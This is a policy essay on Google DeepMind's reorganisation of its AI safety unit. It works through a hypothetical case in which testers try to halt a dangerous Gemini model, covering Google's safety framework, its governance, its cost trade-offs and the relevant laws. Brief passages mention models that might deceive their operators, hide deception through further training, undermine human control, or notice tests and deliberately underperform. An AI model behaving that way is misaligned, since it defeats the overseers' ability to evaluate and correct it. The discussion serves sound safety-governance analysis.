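Later in August, Google told its AI responsibility unit, a group of about 90 people, that it would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal first reported the move after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

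The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically, so its work covers some of the dangers that could justify a halt. It is only part of Google DeepMind's safety staff, although some headlines suggested otherwise. Research teams stayed behind, and some members of the unit asked to join them.

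Google refused those requests, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. The staff feared that the move would make their research less independent and their tests less likely to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to ask. For example, a tester who doesn't know that a new model can run for days without supervision may never test how it behaves over that length of time.

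Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google gave a different reason when it moved similar teams in the opposite direction. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the laboratory would take over the Responsible AI teams from Google Research so that they could work nearer to the people building the models. It isn't clear how many of those people were in the unit that left in 2026, but Google's 2024 reasoning supports the staff's objection. If being near the developers helps safety teams do their work, moving them away makes that work harder, and in its reply Google does not explain why the benefit of sitting with other responsibility teams would outweigh this.

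There is a reasonable case for moving the safety testers to another division, because it could make them freer to criticise the model. At Google DeepMind, a tester ultimately worked for whoever had to deliver Gemini. Banks generally avoid this kind of arrangement by not letting traders manage the people who check the traders' risks. Google has tried something similar before, when Responsible Innovation sat in a compliance office within global affairs, but Google later restructured it.

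Global affairs is an awkward place for independent testers, though. Its president, Kent Walker, is also Google's chief legal officer. His staff must persuade governments that Google's models are safe and that heavy regulation is unnecessary, and a report that Gemini might help somebody build a weapon would make this harder. As a lawyer, Walker might still take such a report very seriously, because hiding it could expose the company to enormous liability. But the unit would be more clearly independent if it reported to Alphabet's board, or to an executive who handled neither products nor lobbying.

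Whether the transfer does much damage will depend on details that Google has not published, especially whether the unit still has automatic access to unfinished models and whether a launch must wait for its tests. The unit's place on the organisation chart would matter much less if it had both. Without them, it could end up evaluating finished models after the important decisions had been made and reporting its findings through the division that speaks for Google in Washington.

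### What an insider needs

An insider has to know about a danger early enough to do something about it. Hassabis can presumably still see almost anything he asks for, but as a chairman who has given up daily management, he has to know what to ask for. Kavukcuoglu has the best view of Gemini. The safety researchers who stayed in the laboratory probably still see a good deal, while the responsibility unit's access is now in doubt.

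A post that the company cannot easily take away also helps influence last, but nobody at the laboratory has one. Pichai could replace Kavukcuoglu, and Google moved 90 people to another division although some of them objected. Hassabis's reputation made him hard to dismiss, but his job still shrank. Even the title of chief executive gave him little protection, because Google could give his authority to a deputy while he kept the title.

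Google's researchers can still credibly threaten to leave, because rival laboratories are eager to hire them. Alphabet's shares fell by 4 per cent on the day of the August announcement, so investors cared who ran the laboratory. But this threat only helps safety if people threaten to leave over safety. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' offers, the hope of getting rich when those companies went public, and frustration at falling behind. Google's natural response is to pay people more and build better models faster, so in a race the fear of losing researchers can make a company less cautious.

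Google would find it especially hard to lose Kavukcuoglu now, because he is the only one of Gemini's leaders who remains and his departure so soon after the others would look terrible. For the moment he probably has more power to insist on a halt than Hassabis had in his last year as chief executive. It is much less clear that he would want to. According to Axios, he wrote in his memo to staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but also that the laboratory must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Field did not expect him to speak out on moral questions as Dean had. He has kept a low profile, and nothing in his record shows what he would do if a safety team asked him to stop Gemini while Pichai and Brin wanted to go on.

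## What would happen if Google DeepMind's safety staff ordered a halt

Nobody outside Google has seen how it would handle a model that its own tests found severely dangerous, so the case here is hypothetical.

Suppose that in spring 2027 Google DeepMind has almost finished a new Gemini model. Engineers across Google already use an early version to write code, and another training run is under way to improve it. Then testers find that the model can guide a small group with modest funds and skills through making a dangerous virus. The safety staff want Google to cancel the release, suspend internal use and stop the training run. The product leaders want to release the model in two weeks because a competitor is about to launch something similar. Nobody is lying, and the test results are worrying but not conclusive.

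### What Google's own rules require

Google's rules for such a case are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. Policies of this kind are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers.

The framework centers on critical capability levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to give itself time to prepare. The hypothetical model has reached the weapons level because it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

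Reaching a level does not by itself stop anything, but Google must then develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for suspicious users. It must test whether the safeguards work, then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may not release the model until "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that argument, so the framework does provide for a halt to release.

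How hard that approval is to get depends on what counts as acceptable. Google may consider how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and what competitors have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk. That may be correct for a single release, but if every laboratory reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. In the hypothetical case, the competitor's launch would strengthen the product leaders' argument.

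The safety staff's other two demands have much less support in the framework:

| What the safety staff want to stop | If the model reaches the weapons level | If the model reaches an AI research level |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Google must first accept the remaining risk | Google must first accept the remaining risk |
| Internal use | Google needs adequate security for the model | Google must also accept the remaining risk of high-risk uses, such as automating AI research |
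| Further training | Google needs adequate security for the model | Google needs adequate security for the model |

The security condition is mainly about preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Each level comes with a recommended degree of security, but Google can decide that less is adequate, for example because other models with similar abilities are no better protected.

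Google has a reasonable argument for treating misuse this way. A model that could help a terrorist does little harm while only vetted employees can use it, and researchers may need to train it further to make it refuse. The argument is much weaker for a model that might deceive its operators, because more training could make it better at hiding the deception. The framework sets a lower threshold for such models, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk from high-risk internal uses and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it can continue training.

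Another weakness is that Google promises a full assessment before a model's first external release, but not before employees start using it. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so its testers may well find a problem earlier. In the hypothetical case, they found it after engineers across the company had begun to rely on the model.

### Who would review the dispute

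Version 3.1 does not identify the "appropriate governance function". Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but names no council or person. The newsletter writer frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. By contrast, the February 2025 version listed three internal councils that might approve Google's response to a worrying test result, including an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind.

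Google's February 2026 responsibility report describes two other bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it is probably the governance function that would consider the safety case. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities, and is unusually powerful for an advisory body.

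Suppose the safety staff take their evidence to the Launch Review forum and it refuses to approve the model. The forum controls the release at this point, but not the weights or the data centres, so training and internal use continue. If the product leaders accept the refusal, the safety staff have stopped only the release, one of the three activities they wanted halted. If the product leaders don't accept it, they can appeal to Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say on major decisions at the laboratory.

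Kavukcuoglu could give the safety staff everything they asked for, at least for a while. As the head of Gemini, he could cancel the launch, restrict access to the weights and tell engineers to stop the run. He probably does not control the data centres, which serve all of Google, so somebody else at the company could use the chips if he stopped using them.

He could also side with the product leaders. The framework gives the safety staff no right to appeal his decision, and the testers who now work in global affairs would have to go through Kent Walker. They could still write to Pichai, as employees did about the Pentagon contract.

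Kavukcuoglu and the people who run the data centres, Search and the cloud business all ultimately answer to Pichai. He could therefore restart a run that Kavukcuoglu had stopped, or put the model into Search after Kavukcuoglu had kept it out of the Gemini app. He could also impose a halt that Kavukcuoglu had refused. If both men want to release the model, only Alphabet's directors and the shareholders who elect them could stop the release from inside the group.

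Alphabet's board could order Pichai to halt the model or dismiss him if he refused. The directors do not hold the weights or operate the data centres, so they would depend on managers to tell them about the problem and to carry out the order. The AGI Futures Council might help, because some directors sit on it. But it discusses long-term risks, so it may not meet in the two weeks before a launch, and the safety staff have no published right to put an item on its agenda.

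Delaware law gives Alphabet's directors some reason to listen. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company for allegedly having no system to monitor food safety. The company's contaminated products had killed three people. A written warning about a weapons risk would make it hard for Alphabet's directors to claim they did not know about it. But they would probably not be liable if they considered the warning and honestly decided the risk was acceptable.

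Brin would probably be involved from the beginning, although he and Page come last on an organisation chart, as the shareholders who can together replace the board. According to The Straits Times, Brin said in June 2026 that he was deeply involved with Gemini and liked to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver. Kavukcuoglu might therefore already know what one of the two controlling shareholders thought of the safety staff's request when he considered it.

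A halt ordered by the safety staff against the product leaders' wishes will last only if Kavukcuoglu and Pichai both support it or at least leave it alone, and the directors and controlling shareholders do not intervene. The product leaders need to persuade only one person with enough authority to reverse it, so the halt is fragile even if most of the people involved are fairly cautious.

### How long each halt might last

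Training would be the easiest activity to stop the same day, but also among the easiest to restart. Engineers save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, so a pause loses very little work, and anyone with access to the latest copy and enough chips can resume the run. The safety staff could make a restart harder by removing most people's access to the saved copies, but they would need Kavukcuoglu's support, and Pichai could restore access.

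A halt to internal use would cause complaints within hours, because teams outside the laboratory would lose a tool they used every day and might not be allowed to know why. Their complaints would be reasonable if the only danger were that a terrorist might misuse the model, since Google's employees are unlikely to do so. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against insiders who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities. The safety staff would therefore probably lose the dispute over internal use unless they had also found signs that the model was deceptive.

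A halt to release is the most likely to last, provided it comes before the launch, when product leaders still need approval. After the launch, somebody would have to order a withdrawal, which would break products that customers had built on the model and might put Google in breach of contracts. The framework provides for sending new evidence to the governance function, which "might" lead to a revised assessment, but it sets no level of danger at which Google must withdraw a model already in use.

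### A restricted release instead

The dispute might well end in a compromise like the phased release of Google's most recent flagship model. On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but offered it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, because hackers might misuse it. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also voluntarily gave the American government early access. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone.

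Argon is an exception to Google's record since ChatGPT, because Google kept a leading model from the public for 13 days for safety reasons while racing its competitors. There is no sign that Kavukcuoglu opposed the restriction, so the case does not show what happens when the safety staff and the head of the laboratory disagree. The delay may also have put Google at only a small disadvantage, since it could still show off the model and gather feedback from testers.

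Google has also become more open about its tests. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with separate sections on independent testing and on whether the model might notice a test and deliberately do badly. It finds that AI is automating some parts of Google's AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process. Such a report gives outsiders claims to check, but Google decides when to publish it.

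In the hypothetical case, product leaders could offer the safety staff the same deal: release the model to a few hundred trusted biologists in two weeks and to everyone else once the safeguards have passed more tests. The framework lets Google skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small group, if the governance function agrees. This would be a good compromise if the biologists were trustworthy and the date of the wider release depended on the tests, but much less useful if Google had already fixed that date. Training and internal use would continue either way.

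### Why the owner and the public would choose differently

Even a well-informed, honest owner could reject a halt that would benefit everyone else.

Suppose that releasing the model now has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, of which Alphabet would bear $50 billion through lawsuits and lost business. Waiting four weeks would remove the danger but cost Alphabet $2 billion. The expected loss from releasing now is $10 billion for society as a whole, five times the cost of waiting. Alphabet's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, a quarter of the cost of waiting. Even if they agreed on these figures, safety staff who counted the harm to society could favour waiting while product leaders who counted only Alphabet's losses favoured release.

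The $2 billion is a reasonable guess. The Straits Times reported that Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, or about $560 million a day. Google could use the chips for something else during a halt, so this isn't the cost of a delay, but it gives some idea of how expensive a few weeks might feel.

With these stakes, society gains from waiting if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent, but Alphabet gains only if it is above 4 per cent. Their interests conflict when the risk is between those figures. Existing tests probably cannot distinguish a 0.2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one, so more testing might not settle the dispute.

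The table varies three of the assumptions. A false alarm is a warning about a model that would have done no harm. Each week of delay costs $0.5 billion.

| Case | Society's expected loss from release | Alphabet's expected loss from release | Cost of delay | Better for society | Better for Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Wait | Release |
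| Half of all warnings are false alarms | $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $2 billion | Wait | Release |
| Nine in ten are false alarms | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | $2 billion | Release | Release |
| Alphabet would bear $300 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Wait | Wait |
| The delay lasts half a week | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | Wait | Wait |
| The delay lasts 26 weeks | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | Release | Release |

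The safety staff's halts would do society more good than harm unless more than four in five were false alarms. But product leaders would see a team that was wrong that often as nearly always wrong, and it would probably lose its influence inside Google by its second or third mistake.

Waiting would be cheaper for Alphabet only if it expected to bear at least $200 billion of the harm, or a fifth of the total. Alphabet is worth well over a trillion dollars, so it could pay. But victims would have to prove that Gemini had caused the disaster and that Google was at fault, which might be impossible after an epidemic.

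The safety staff have the most room to bargain over the length of the delay. On these numbers, Alphabet should accept a delay of up to one week, while society should accept up to twenty weeks. If the safety staff can divide their request into short, useful tests, they are more likely to get the first one, though they would have to argue for each extension.

The calculation leaves out what users lose when a good model arrives late. If that added $3 billion to the cost of four weeks' delay, waiting would still be better for society, but by a smaller margin. The calculation also assumes that a month of work would remove the danger completely, which rarely happens. If the work only halved the risk, the benefit of waiting would fall to $5 billion, about the same as the cost. The safety staff therefore have a good reason to explain what they would do with the time.

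### What the law adds

Legislators can deter the owner from a reckless release by making it more expensive, or they can give someone else the power to stop it. Current laws do a little of both.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to whichever company trains a frontier model, defined by the amount of computing used in training. Its strictest duties apply if that company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so Google could not avoid them by moving the training to a small subsidiary. Gemini's developer under the act is presumably Google LLC, since DeepMind Technologies has no chips of its own.

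SB 53 requires Google to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google released the hypothetical model without the approval that its framework requires, it would be breaking the law. Google must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. But no official can order a halt under the law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 per cent of the $2 billion that four weeks' delay would cost. Google can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

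**New York.** The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, before the hypothetical dispute. The legislature's original bill banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have given the safety staff a strong legal argument. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and will face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Like SB 53, the act applies to the developer and gives no official the power to order a halt.

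The European Union's AI Act is considerably stronger. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. In the example above, waiting would be cheaper if the chance of such a fine were more than one in eight.

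Google has also signed the act's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This promise goes further than Google's own framework because it covers training and all internal use. The safety staff could reasonably cite it against the product leaders. However, Google itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to the European market, so the Commission probably could not stop a training run in the United States.

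The quickest way to stop a model is still an emergency order from Washington under its national security powers. On 12 June 2026, such an order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone to be sure of complying, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). The government was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards and search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models had it too. Within two weeks the government was facing a lawsuit over the restrictions, according to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026).

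That order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar order against Google could bar many of DeepMind's London staff, including safety researchers, from using the model they were trying to fix. It would halt release and much internal use, but the government would set the terms, and the safety staff would have no say in when the halt ended.

### What protects the person who reports the danger

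If Google overruled the safety staff, one of them might want to tell the authorities. The risk to that person would depend heavily on where they work.

In California, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Google may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or enforce a contract that forbids such a report. The risk must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as the hypothetical virus would be. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but SB 53 does not protect reports to a newspaper. An ordinary engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

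SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Google must update an employee who files a report every month, and pass the reports and its responses to the developer's officers and directors every quarter. This is the closest thing the safety staff have to a right to be heard above Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. But it is far too slow for a launch two weeks away, and if the developer is Google LLC, the reports don't have to reach Alphabet's independent directors.

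The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, so employees in New York would depend on the state's general labour law, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it mainly helps people working in member states.

Most of DeepMind's London staff would have to rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996 for protection if they reported a dangerous model. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting a likely danger to somebody's health or safety in the public interest, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. Protection is strongest for reports to the employer or an official regulator and much harder to get for reports to the press. The obvious body to tell about a dangerous model is the UK AI Security Institute,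 which tests models before release. Google DeepMind told Fortune that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). But the institute tests by agreement with companies and cannot forbid a release. If Google dismissed a tester for speaking out, an employment tribunal could award compensation but could not order Google to switch off the model.
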